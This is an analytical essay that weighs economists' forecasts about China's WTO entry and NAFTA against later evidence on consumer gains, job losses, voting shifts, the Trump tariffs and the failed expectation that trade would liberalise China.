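Prices show the gains more directly, and researchers who examined them found much larger gains. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager compared products that faced a lot of new Chinese competition with products that faced little. According to *Testing the "China Shock"* (Lincicome 2020), they estimated that this competition saved American consumers over $202 billion between 2000 and 2007. That is $101,250 for each factory job lost, or more than two years of an average factory worker's pay.

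The estimate has also changed. Heckman and Fang put the gain at $411,000 per job, close to the figure in a later version of Jaravel and Sager's paper.

Much of the price fall came from American firms cutting their profit margins to compete. If a sofa maker in North Carolina lowers its price by $50 without lowering its costs, the buyer gains $50 and the owner loses $50, so the country gains nothing on that sofa. A total for consumers includes the buyer's gain but not the owner's loss, so it overstates the national gain.

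Liang Bai and Sebastian Stumpner, whom Lincicome also cites, found a smaller effect. They estimate that Chinese imports lowered the yearly rise in consumer goods prices by 0.19 percentage points from 2004 to 2015, which left prices about 2 percent lower after eleven years than they would have been. A family that spends $15,000 a year on goods would save about $300 a year.

### The case for the original forecast

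Defenders of the consensus can argue that later research found small national gains, as economists had forecast. For NAFTA, the later figures come from Caliendo and Parro's 2015 study.

| Effect on | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US, from NAFTA | About 0.1% of GDP | +0.08% welfare |
| Mexico, from NAFTA | 2% to 5% of GDP | +1.31% welfare |
| Canada, from NAFTA | Nothing noticeable | −0.06% welfare |
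| US, from China | About 0.06% of consumption | +0.2% welfare |

The two figures for China measure different things. The trade commission simulated China's tariff cuts, while Caliendo and colleagues simulated seven years of Chinese productivity growth, a far bigger change. The forecasters still deserve credit, because such a large surge in trade left the United States slightly better off.

Lincicome makes the fullest case for the decision to grant PNTR. He points to China's own reforms and argues that if Congress had kept Chinese goods out, Americans would have imported many of the same goods from other countries. Phil Levy, a White House economist under President George W. Bush, recalled two cases in which American producers asked for tariffs on Chinese goods. The importers said they would switch to suppliers in countries such as Vietnam or India, and in one case they expected the switch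 to take three weeks.

Lincicome also cites an estimate by Robert Lawrence, who signed the 2000 letter, that Chinese imports displaced about 97,000 factory workers a year. That was less than a fifth of all factory workers who lost their jobs involuntarily. National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock* (2024) compares 200,000 lost jobs a year with the five million workers who leave their employers in a typical month. Lawrence's comparison is fairer, because many of those five million quit.

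It is also unclear whether tariffs would repair the damage now. In later work on trade with China, Caliendo and Parro found that the recent trade war made Americans worse off and did not undo the uneven effects of the China shock.

Heckman and Fang add that automation was eliminating factory jobs anyway. Manufacturing's share of American employment had been falling for decades. Caliendo and colleagues extended the trend of 1967 to 1999 and found that it alone would have reduced manufacturing to 12.8 percent of private-sector jobs by 2007. The actual share was 11.9 percent, and they attribute about a third of the difference to China. Both sides of the argument agree that most of the fall in factory jobs before the 2008 recession had causes other than China. Bloom and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the idea of offsetting gains, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson, writing for Equitable Growth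 (2025), both attribute about a quarter of that fall to China.

Heckman and Fang's strongest figure for automation is much less convincing. They cite an analysis that attributes about 88 percent of the factory jobs lost in the 2000s to productivity growth, which includes automation. This matches a 2015 calculation by Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of how many workers the later output would have required at the earlier productivity. But imports can raise productivity too. When Chinese competition closes the least efficient furniture plants, the industry's average output per worker rises, and the calculation attributes those lost jobs to productivity growth.

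Automation also doesn't explain the timing well. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the US had 17.0 million factory jobs in 1991, 17.1 million in 2000 and 13.9 million in 2007. Through the 1990s, manufacturing's share of jobs fell because the rest of the economy grew, and a plant could shrink slowly by not replacing people who retired. After 2000, the number of factory jobs fell by almost a fifth in seven years, which is hard to do without layoffs.

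### Where the defence falls short

The agreement between the forecasts and the later estimates is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. In Caliendo and Parro's model of NAFTA, as in the models of the 1990s, workers change industries freely. Everyone in a country earns the same wage, so the model cannot show any group of American workers losing. If workers cannot in fact move so easily, the forecasts and the later estimates are biased in the same direction.

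Solow also said that the comparison of gains and losses was "not even close", which is harder to defend than the claim that the country gained. About 17 million people worked in manufacturing in 1991. *Trade Adjustment* found that those with high exposure earned about $20,000 less over the next 16 years than those with low exposure. If the average factory worker lost half that much, the total loss would be $170 billion, or almost $11 billion a year.

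The net gain of $19 billion a year estimated by Caliendo and colleagues already subtracts some losses of this kind. Depending on how much of these losses it subtracts, the winners gained between a little under two and nearly three times as much as the losers lost. The policy therefore passes the test of potential compensation, but by a modest margin. If Jaravel and Sager's $202 billion is a yearly saving and all of it is a national gain, the ratio is about 19 to 1 and Solow was right. The verdict depends mostly on which estimate of the gains is correct, since they differ by a factor of ten.

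Economists in 2000 knew about automation, so they had reason to expect workers to recover slowly from trade losses. If machines were already eliminating factory jobs across the country, a laid-off machinist had fewer places to look for similar work. Automation therefore does not excuse the forecast that workers would suffer only temporarily.

These totals measure what people can buy, but job loss also does other harm. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), Pierce and Schott found that deaths from suicide and drug overdoses rose more in the counties that PNTR exposed to more competition, especially among white men. Neither the forecasts nor the later welfare estimates include those deaths.

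## How local losses changed national politics

The gains economists forecast depended on the trade policy staying in place. The trade commission's simulation assumed a permanent cut in China's tariffs and did not model how voters might respond. But people in the places that lost from trade could vote for candidates for Congress and president who promised to reverse the policy. Solow had considered unions' opposition to a pending deal, which differs from opposition by people who have already lost their jobs because of one.

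Economists could have accounted for a backlash against globalization within standard trade theory. In a review of research on the subject, Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021) discuss how such a backlash can arise in standard trade models that include what they call globalization's "social footprint".

Local losses change national policy only if people in the damaged places vote differently, parties change their positions on trade, and a government acts on the new positions. There is fairly good evidence that people voted differently, but less that parties changed their positions as a result. The move from new positions to higher tariffs depended mostly on one president.

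### NAFTA and the Democrats

Before NAFTA, the counties most exposed to it voted more Democratic than other counties. Many were in the upper South and made clothing, textiles or shoes. In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2024), Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues traced what happened to these counties afterwards. They measured exposure much as McLaren and Hakobyan had, but had annual employment figures, so they could see when the losses began.

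From the mid-1980s to 1993, employment followed the same trend in the quarter of counties most exposed to NAFTA and the quarter least exposed. By 2000, employment in the most exposed quarter had fallen about 5 to 7 percent behind, according to the American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024), an interview with two of the economists who studied these counties. In a draft of their paper, Choi and colleagues (2022) put the loss at between 1.8 and 3.4 jobs per 100 residents. The population of the most exposed counties did not fall in response. Petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance covered only about 5 percent of the lost jobs.

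Most of these counties were not the ones that Chinese imports later hit. The correlation between the two kinds of exposure is only 0.17, and the job losses look much the same after adjusting for Chinese imports.

Voters shifted towards the Republicans at about the same time as the jobs were lost. By the early 2000s, the Republican share of the presidential vote in the most exposed counties had risen by roughly 5 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and the most exposed counties were at least as Republican as any other group. A 5-point shift turns an evenly split county into one with a 10-point Republican lead.

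The shift toward Republicans is surprising because more Republicans than Democrats in Congress had voted for NAFTA. Choi and colleagues draw on the historian Timothy Minchin to explain it. Many white Democrats already agreed with Republicans about abortion and guns, but stayed with their party for economic reasons such as protection from imports. When a Democratic president pushed NAFTA through, they lost a reason to stay.

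A survey that interviewed about 750 people in both 1992 and 1994 supports this. About 26 percent moved towards the Republicans between the interviews. People who had wanted limits on imports in 1992 were 8 percentage points more likely to move than the rest. The gap remained after accounting for their views on abortion, immigration, government help for Black Americans, gay people in the military and health reform. In a larger set of surveys, the shift among opponents of free trade was strongest for white men, white people without degrees and opponents of abortion.

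The county result is less secure, because the Republican gain shrinks when Choi and colleagues let counties with different shares of college graduates follow different trends. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, since people without degrees are more hostile to free trade. That is probably true, but less-educated white voters were also leaving the Democrats in places that faced no competition from Mexico. I would treat 5 points as the upper end of the plausible range.

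### Chinese imports helped each party in turn

The evidence on China is more mixed. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports. As in their earlier work, they isolated the import growth that came from changes in China.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place | Statistical strength |
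|---|---|---|
| Turnout in House elections, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | Clear |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | No detectable effect |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | Just significant |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it, 2002–2016 | +13 points | Borderline |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | Borderline |
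| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 point | Borderline |

Republicans could win more seats without more votes because they seem to have gained in competitive districts and lost ground in safe ones. If their vote share falls from 70 to 66 percent in one district and rises from 48 to 51 percent in another, their average share drops by half a point, but they gain a seat.

The political effects of the trade shock depended on a district's racial makeup. Conservative Republicans gained in districts where most residents were non-Hispanic whites, and liberal Democrats gained in the others. Moderate Democrats lost in both. Because the great majority of districts had white majorities, Republicans made a net gain.

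Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems right. Their presidential estimates are positive in every version, but the 2008 estimate varies by a factor of more than three depending on which local characteristics they adjust for. The table shows the versions with the most adjustments, which are near the low end.

*Did trade liberalization with China influence US elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found a shift in the opposite direction, towards the Democrats. It measured exposure by the tariff gap that PNTR closed, and compared the 2000s with the 1990s. In a 2021 draft, Che and colleagues report that a county at the 75th percentile of exposure shifted 2.2 points towards the Democrats in House elections, relative to one at the 25th. The shift peaked in 2008 and had disappeared by 2016. They found no significant effect on presidential votes.

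The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Autor and colleagues' study of Congress covers the period from 2002, so it could not show a move towards the Democrats relative to the 1990s. In both studies, exposed places moved towards the Republicans after about 2008.

Che and colleagues also suggest a possible reason for the turn. Voters in exposed places may simply have followed whichever party was more likely to restrict trade. To compare the parties, they looked at how Democrats and Republicans who had barely won their seats voted on trade bills, since narrow winners from the two parties represent fairly similar districts. In the early 2000s, under a pro-trade Republican president, the Democrats were much more likely to vote for restrictions. From 2012 to 2016, after the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to trade agreements, the Republicans were at least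 as likely to do so, though this estimate is imprecise.

A forecaster in 2000 could have predicted a backlash on this basis, but not which party would benefit.

### Trade, status and immigration

Many political scientists doubt that economic losses explain much of Donald Trump's support in 2016. Diana Mutz's *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. People whose own finances had worsened were no more likely than others to switch to Trump. Worries about the status of white Americans at home and of the United States in the world were better predictors of switching.

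This is good evidence against the idea that Trump's new voters were mostly people who had just lost their jobs, but weaker evidence against the idea that trade changed how places voted. Chinese imports had levelled off by 2012, so a voter who left the Democrats over a plant closure in 2005 would not count as one of Trump's new voters. Mutz also treated hostility to trade and fear of China as signs that voters felt their status was threatened, but someone in a furniture town might hold both views because the plant closed.

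People do not vote only on their own finances. Colantone and Stanig (2018) found in *Global Competition and Brexit* that support for leaving the European Union in Britain's 2016 referendum was higher in regions that Chinese imports had hit harder. Their index of exposure ranged from 0.06 in Camden and the City of London to 0.75 in Leicester, according to a summary published by LSE. They also found that individuals responded to the state of their region's economy regardless of their own situation.

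Immigration was a central issue in that campaign, and people's views on it were strongly linked to how they voted. But the number of immigrants in a region did not predict support for leaving, except when counting only those from countries that had joined the EU more recently. In a 2016 version of the study, Colantone and Stanig report that attitudes towards immigration were more closely linked to the import shock than to actual immigration.

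James Bisbee likewise found that people in the United States who lived near businesses affected by Chinese competition became more negative about immigration as well as trade, according to the Niskanen Center's *Did Chinese trade competition increase nativism and elect Trump*. If so, a trade shock can change how people feel about outsiders, and trade and identity should not be treated as rival explanations. An analysis that adjusts for those feelings would remove part of trade's effect.

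The pattern extends beyond Britain and America. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007 and found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports gave more support to nationalist and isolationist parties. Those countries' histories of race and immigration differ from America's, so the American results are less likely to be a coincidence of geography.

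### Deciding an election without being the main cause

Trump won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016 by less than one percentage point each. Autor and colleagues calculated that if Chinese import competition had grown half as much from 2000 to 2014, he would have lost all three states and the presidency. The calculation assumes that trade affected the result only through local vote shares, and that nothing else about the campaign would have changed.

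Between 2000 and 2016, the change in the Republican share of the vote had a standard deviation of about 10 points across counties. The difference between a county with high exposure to China and one with low exposure explains about 1 point. Most of the variation had other causes, so trade was not necessarily the main reason people voted for Trump. But the election was so close that anything that moved 1 percent of voters in the right states was enough to decide it, and several things probably moved that many.

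The distinction matters less to a forecaster than to a historian, because a policy is at risk if the people it hurts can tip a close election, even when most voters are concerned with other things. *Help for the Heartland?*, a later study of tariffs by Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), notes that majority opinion in the United States never turned against globalization.

### From votes to tariffs

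Members of Congress responded to local losses. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall (2015), whose work Autor and colleagues summarize, found that representatives from districts with more Chinese import competition cast more protectionist votes on trade bills. The effect was about the same in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones, where a few angry voters are most likely to change the result.

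By 2016, the presidential candidates were competing to oppose trade agreements. Hillary Clinton rejected the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed agreement among countries around the Pacific. Bernie Sanders wanted to reverse NAFTA and PNTR, and Trump called for a 45 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Gao, Raess and Zeng (2023), in *China's Entry into the WTO*, attribute the Democrats' change of position partly to competition for blue-collar voters in strategically important states.

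They also describe how China had become richer, more assertive and more tightly controlled by the Communist Party, and how officials in both American parties had come to see it as a threat. That view might have led to some tariffs even if every laid-off worker had found a better job.

In 2018 and 2019, Trump raised the average US tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 percent to 21.0 percent. China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8.0 percent to 21.8 percent. Under President Joe Biden, a Democrat, the US tariffs changed little. After Trump returned to office in 2025, he raised tariffs again, this time on goods from most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used for many of them did not authorize tariffs, and he imposed new ones under other laws.

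### Votes without jobs

The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not bring back the jobs. Autor, Beck and colleagues followed employment in 722 commuting zones until the end of 2023 and found no measurable gain in the places whose industries the tariffs protected. Imports from the targeted countries fell and the protected industries sold more, but at least half the increase in sales came from higher prices. These industries' spending on machinery also rose considerably more than their spending on wages.

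China's retaliation reduced employment at first, especially on farms, though the effect faded. The US government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation between late 2018 and early 2020, many times what it spent on Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) found that retaliation against the tariffs contributed to Republican losses in the 2018 House elections. Over a longer period, however, Autor, Beck and colleagues estimate that the tariffs' protection raised Trump's share of the vote in 2020 and 2024 by an average of 0.8 points relative to 2016, while retaliation and farm subsidies made almost no difference. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.5 points.

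The gains were larger in swing states. By this estimate, Trump would still have become president in 2024 without these gains, but he would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan and won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes.

People in places protected by the tariffs were no more likely than others to report a rise in income, so they did not seem to think the tariffs had made them richer. In a national poll in August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 percent agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Autor, Beck and colleagues conclude that voters rewarded Trump for confronting China.

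They add that the reward was greatest in places that Chinese imports had damaged in the 2000s, with a predicted gain of 1.07 points, compared with 0.46 elsewhere. However, those places also received more than twice as much tariff protection, and the gain per unit of protection was about the same in both groups. The figures therefore don't show that damaged places responded more strongly to the same amount of protection.

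### How a reversal reduces the gains

*The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the 2018 tariffs cost American buyers of imports $51 billion a year. Much of that went to the Treasury as tariff revenue or to American producers as higher prices, which left a net loss of $7.2 billion, or 0.04 percent of GDP. The gains from trade were also small. Caliendo and colleagues' estimate of the gain from China's growth comes to about 0.13 percent of GDP, so the loss from the first round of tariffs alone was nearly a third as large.

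These yearly figures understate the harm of a reversal, because the losses come early while the gains continue. In an invented example, an agreement brings winners $20 billion a year and costs displaced workers $10 billion a year for its first 20 years. Over 40 years, the gains are $800 billion and the losses $200 billion, a ratio of four to one. If voters end the agreement after 20 years, the gains stop at $400 billion, but the workers have already lost the full $200 billion, so the ratio falls to two to one.

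PNTR increased trade by removing the threat of higher tariffs, so a credible new threat should discourage some of the investment that PNTR encouraged, even before any tariff rises.

Ending an agreement also harms people whose work has come to depend on it. In *The Economics and Politics of Revoking NAFTA*, Auer, Bonadio and Levchenko estimated that revoking NAFTA would reduce American welfare by about 0.2 percent, and Canadian and Mexican welfare by about 2 percent. For American workers, the effects would range from a loss of 2.7 percent in some industries to a gain of 2.26 percent in others. Compensating the people who lost from the agreement could have cost little compared with revoking it, if compensation had kept them from wanting to end it, but none of these studies tested whether it would have.

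## The forecast that trade would change China

Officials in both American parties came to see China as a threat partly because it had not changed as their predecessors had hoped. From the mid-1990s, the US followed a policy of engagement, drawing China into trade and international institutions partly in the hope of changing it. This hope also helped win support for PNTR. When members of Congress doubted that a one-party state deserved normal trade status, supporters of PNTR argued that trade was the best way to loosen the party's control. The economists' letter of 2000 supported a mild version of this claim.

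### From lower tariffs to political rights

Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, made the fullest case on 8 March, the day he sent the PNTR bill to Congress. He began with China's state-owned firms, which employed workers and had traditionally run the schools, clinics and shops they used. He said this gave the Communist Party much of its power. He predicted that once China lowered its tariffs, foreign competition would shrink these firms and people would leave them faster. The government would no longer be "everyone's employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny all rolled into one".

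People who could make their own careers would then "demand a greater say". China would also abolish its tariffs on information technology by 2005, which would make phones and internet connections cheaper. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year. Clinton acknowledged that the Chinese government was trying to control the internet, but said this was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". Finally, an international body could for the first time review some of China's most important decisions.

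At the April 2000 White House briefing, Solow said that economic development would do more for human rights in China than annual speeches by presidents and members of Congress. He had spent a couple of months in Helsinki during the Gorbachev years and often saw Russians on trade missions looking and pointing. Finland had become far richer than the Soviet Union, and he thought that seeing this taught the visitors more than any number of speeches. He expected a similar effect in China, though it "may be a tougher nut to crack". Summers recalled that people used to judge a country's freedom by whether it had more telephones than televisions, because television only works one way. Sperling conceded that China had a mixed record of keeping its agreements, but expected it to do better under pressure from more than 130 countries at once.

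A forecast that depends on a chain of events is less likely to come true than any single step in it. If each of four steps has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, all four will succeed only about 24 percent of the time. Clinton's argument was stronger than a single chain, because private jobs, the internet and WTO rulings might each have opened up China without the others. But none of them could produce political rights unless the party gave way, and he expected it to do so mainly because it needed economic growth.

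### A forecast with dates

Most forecasts about Chinese politics were too vague to score. The main exception was a 1996 article in the magazine *The National Interest* by Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor and former defence official. He predicted that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by 2015. Freedom House is an American organization that rates every country each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, based on its political rights and civil liberties.

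Rowen based this on the fact that, leaving aside countries that got rich by exporting oil, every country with an income of at least $8,000 a person was at least Partly Free. He measured income in 1995 dollars at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries. China was growing fast enough to reach about that level by 2015.

Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, recalculated China's income and moved the date to 2020. He joked that the date might appear to be slipping by a year every year. In *When will the Chinese people be free?* (2007), he returned to 2015 as the date for Partly Free and added that China would be Free by 2025 if its economy and schooling kept improving.

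| Year of forecast | What Rowen expected | Freedom House's rating at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | At least Partly Free by 2015 | Not Free |
| 2001 | At least Partly Free by 2020 | Not Free |
| 2007 | Partly Free by 2015 | Not Free |
| 2007 | Free by 2025 | Not Free |

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives China 9 out of 100, with 11 of 60 points for civil liberties and −2 of 40 for political rights. The political rights score can be negative because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic makeup of a territory. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, gives China 0.04 on a scale of liberal democracy from 0 to 1, ranking it 171st of 179 countries. South Korea scores 0.74 and Taiwan 0.70.

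Yet Rowen was right about income. His $8,000 threshold was equivalent to about $12,400 in 2014, after adjusting for American inflation. The American Interest's *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* (2015) put China's income per person at $13,216 by about then. Trading Economics' *China GDP per capita PPP* puts it at $23,846 in 2024, in 2021 dollars, which is about two-thirds above the inflation-adjusted threshold. These comparisons are rough because statisticians have revised their estimates of Chinese prices several times, but China clearly passed the threshold without becoming freer.

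By Rowen's count in 2001, all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 were at least Partly Free. This pattern was weaker evidence than it looked, partly because the sample was small. Even if one rich country in eleven were an exception in the long run, a sample that size would contain no exceptions about 5 percent of the time. The countries were also not independent cases, since many were neighbours or allies that had become democratic for related reasons.

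Most of them were also the wrong comparison for China, because they were already democracies when they got rich. They are little evidence of whether a dictatorship will give up power as it gets rich. Rowen named six countries that became democracies at about the right level of income: Spain, Portugal, Chile, Argentina, Taiwan and South Korea. But he chose them because they had made the change, so they can't show how often it happens. Taiwan and South Korea also depended on the US for their defence, so the US had an influence over them that it never had over China.

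Rowen knew of several objections. He admitted in 2001 that no strong theory explained the link between income and freedom, and he considered that the party might stay legitimate as long as it made people richer. *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010), an abridged reprint of his 2007 article, quotes research by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that found "no evidence of a causal effect" of income on democracy. In their view, some countries had long been on a path that led to both wealth and democracy.

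The reprint also cites Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who found that political change can lag behind economic change by about two decades. With such a lag, the forecast could still come true in the 2030s. But Rowen knew about the lag when he named his dates, and China has moved away from democracy since 2012.

### Where the argument broke down

The early steps in the forecast mostly happened. People got richer, and the share of China's population in extreme poverty fell from 83 percent in 1990 to under 1 percent in 2018, according to CFR Education's *After WTO Accession*. Much of this would have happened without the WTO, since China was growing fast before it joined. Many people also left state firms for private ones, and more than a billion now use the internet.

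There is some evidence that attitudes changed too. Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, cites surveys in which young, educated city-dwellers and people with ties abroad are on average more liberal and less nationalistic than other Chinese. He counts this as a success for engagement, but it is only a partial one, because the surveys compare groups of people, and those who already hold liberal views may be more likely to travel or work for a foreign company.

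The argument wrongly assumed that the party would allow what people wanted. In 2007, Rowen wrote that the party could keep control and risk economic stagnation, or let go and risk losing power. Clinton had described much the same dilemma. Instead, the party gave up a lot of economic control and kept political control. It let people choose their jobs and buy their homes, and it took credit for their rising incomes.

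The internet turned out to be easier to control than Clinton expected. The Chinese government blocked foreign websites and made domestic internet companies responsible for what their users posted. This kind of censorship can work without stopping every message, as long as it makes forbidden material inconvenient for most people to reach and organizing a protest dangerous for the rest. Summers's comparison of telephones and televisions is also less convincing now, because a smartphone is both, and the police can use it to find its owner.

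After Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the government cracked down on dissent, expanded surveillance and detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in the Xinjiang region. New technology gave it other ways to exert the control it had lost when people left state workplaces.

### What China did about the trade rules

China promised to do far more than cut tariffs. It had to revise hundreds of laws and regulations, according to the US Trade Representative's yearly assessment, the *2017 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance*. It had to meet all the key commitments by 11 December 2006.

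China carried out many of its measurable commitments. Johnston notes that its official tariffs are much lower than in the 1990s and that the largest drop came after it joined the WTO. According to USTR's *2016 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* (2017), American goods exports to China had risen 505 percent since 2001. China's own growth explains much of that increase, but the forecast that American firms would sell far more there was correct.

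China's record is mixed on barriers that are harder to measure. Johnston cites an index of restrictions on trade in services from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It shows that between 2014 and 2018, China's barriers fell in 8 of 22 sectors, rose in 10 and stayed the same in 4, though most of the increases were small. He also says there is "no doubt" that barriers incompatible with WTO rules persisted, including weak protection of intellectual property and theft of technology.

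It's easy to check whether a country has cut a tariff, but much harder to prove that an official told a foreign firm to share its designs if it wanted a licence. Rowen's 2001 paper contains an early warning of this problem. In 1994, lawyers in Shanghai reported that when they asked the tax bureau about changes in the law, it advised them to hire the bureau's own consulting company. Rowen also predicted that local officials' protection of local firms would cause many disputes under WTO rules.

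Clinton told his audience in March 2000 that American companies would be able to sell in China without having to transfer valuable technology. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still lists technology transfer among American complaints, along with industrial plans, state-owned enterprises, subsidies and excess capacity.

In January 2018, the Trump administration's trade office concluded that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO on terms" that failed to secure an open, market-oriented trade regime, the South China Morning Post reported in *US support for China's 2001 WTO entry a mistake, Trump administration says*. The administration was preparing to restrict Chinese trade at the time. A year earlier, the same office had stressed a "dramatic expansion in trade and investment". China had not changed that much in a year, so the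 harsher judgment partly reflected the change of government in Washington. But the next administration largely agreed with it. Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, said that China had "retained and expanded its state-led, non-market approach", the Oman Observer reported.

A later report from the trade office attributed the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economic system rather than to its periodic breaches of WTO rules, according to *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The office is a party to these disputes, but this admission weakens its own case that China cheated. Sperling had allowed for some cheating, but he and his colleagues were less prepared for a China that kept many of the rules and still didn't become an American-style market economy.

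### Forecasts of collapse

Other experts made the opposite mistake and expected WTO entry to cause mass unemployment or unrest in China. William Jefferies, an economist at SOAS in London, collected their forecasts in a 2021 article, *China's Accession to the WTO and the Collapse That Never Was*, which he summarized on the Marxist Sociology Blog.

Jefferies reports that World Bank forecasters expected employment in China's car industry to fall by 3 to 40 percent. Others thought China had too many steelworks when it made 190 million tonnes of steel a year. By 2020 it made 1,053 million. He also attributes to the US Congress a warning that "unchecked social unrest" could bring down the political system. The economist Jeffrey Sachs thought that China's long-term political crisis would probably be worse than Russia's.

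Jefferies is a hostile critic of mainstream economics, and he treats some milder forecasts as predictions of collapse. The World Trade Organization's warning that millions of families would face "significant hardship" was reasonable, since state firms laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Steel output is also a poor test of a forecast about jobs, because a modern mill can make more steel with fewer people. But the predictions that China would break down politically and that its heavy industry could not survive foreign competition were wrong. China is now the world's largest producer and exporter of cars, and American officials complain that it makes too much steel.

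The optimists and the pessimists both expected competition to weaken China's state firms. Clinton, who called them "state-owned dinosaurs", thought it would shrink them and reduce the party's control. The pessimists thought it would destroy them and might bring down the party too. Few in either group expected the government to close the worst firms, keep the strongest, let private companies grow alongside them and use the proceeds to pay for new industries.

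Some experts continued to forecast the party's fall after China's economy had succeeded. *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* predicted it in 2015, although it acknowledged that the party had repeatedly outlasted such predictions. Herscovitch (2013) was closer to the truth when he argued in *Accountable Authoritarianism* that China would remain undemocratic.

### Was democracy ever the aim?

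Scholars disagree about whether American officials expected China to become a democracy. If they did not, its failure to become one would not count as a forecasting error. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served in the Obama administration, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that supporters of engagement "foresaw inevitable and increasing openness in China". The journalist James Mann had made a similar charge in *The China Fantasy* (2007). He asked what would happen if China were fully integrated into the world economy but still undemocratic 25 or 30 years later, and Axios put the question back to him in *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018). Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, made the case at book length in *Getting China Wrong* (2022). *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) likewise treats the expectation of a more liberal China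 as one of the two main assumptions behind American policy.

Johnston calls such accounts caricatures, and Lincicome largely agrees. Johnston argues that officials expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal, but thought that a more liberal government would also require outside pressure and a change of mind within the party. He quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, who said in 1997 that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Robert Kapp, who lobbied for PNTR on behalf of American businesses, told the Senate that it was "not going to create a multi-party electoral democracy in Beijing".

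Officials had other reasons for engagement. Summers said at the April briefing that major shifts in the world economy had often led to wars, and that the agreement would improve the chances of peace in the Pacific. *Twenty Years' Crisis?*, a scholarly study of the arguments for engagement, finds that successive administrations did not rely only on the idea that trade would make China more cooperative.

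The timing of officials' claims offers one test of Johnston's account. If they were overselling to win votes, their boldest claims should come from the PNTR campaign. Clinton did say in March 2000 that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", but in the same speech he said that WTO membership "doesn't guarantee" political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, he told employees of an internet firm that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. His boldest statement came in early 1997, three years before the vote, when he compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." So he seems to have believed at least some of what he later told Congress.

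Working-level officials appear to have expected less. Johnston cites Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China for decades and wrote that American policy aimed almost entirely to change China's behaviour abroad. Jeffrey Bader, who handled Asia in President Obama's White House, recalled that changing China's political system was not one of the goals. However, both were looking back after the hope had failed, when it was easier to say they had never shared it. Forecasts they wrote at the time would be better evidence.

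Johnston's argument from the administration's actions has a similar weakness. He points out that human rights were a low priority, and that one of Clinton's diplomats later accused the president of undermining the State Department's work on them. This could mean that the administration did not care much about political change, but it could also mean that officials expected trade to bring it about, as Solow did when he compared development favourably with speeches.

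Johnston is right that few senior officials promised that China would become democratic, but they could still be wrong about where it was heading. Clinton said that WTO membership would move China "faster and further in the right direction", and a listener would have concluded from his joke about Jell-O that Chinese censorship would fail. Johnston himself finds essentially no improvement in political and civil rights, and considerable regression under Xi. The hedges make the officials look more careful, but they did not prepare Congress for China to become much richer without becoming freer.

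Johnston has a better defence of engagement as a whole. In 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which he hoped to draw China into international arrangements, including trade, arms control, the environment and human rights. By Johnston's count, China had become more supportive of the existing rules in all of them except human rights.

### China without engagement

Clinton also claimed that accepting China would do more good than rejecting it. China's present lack of freedom doesn't refute that, because rejection might have been worse.

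The US had briefly tried a tougher approach. In 1993 Clinton made the renewal of China's trade status depend on progress in human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later. Johnston says the condition brought no improvement. In *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018), a set of replies to Campbell and Ratner, a former official who had to carry out the policy said it failed because Washington set one American interest against another. One year of a policy that divided the government is a weak test of steady pressure, but it gives no reason to think that pressure would have worked better.

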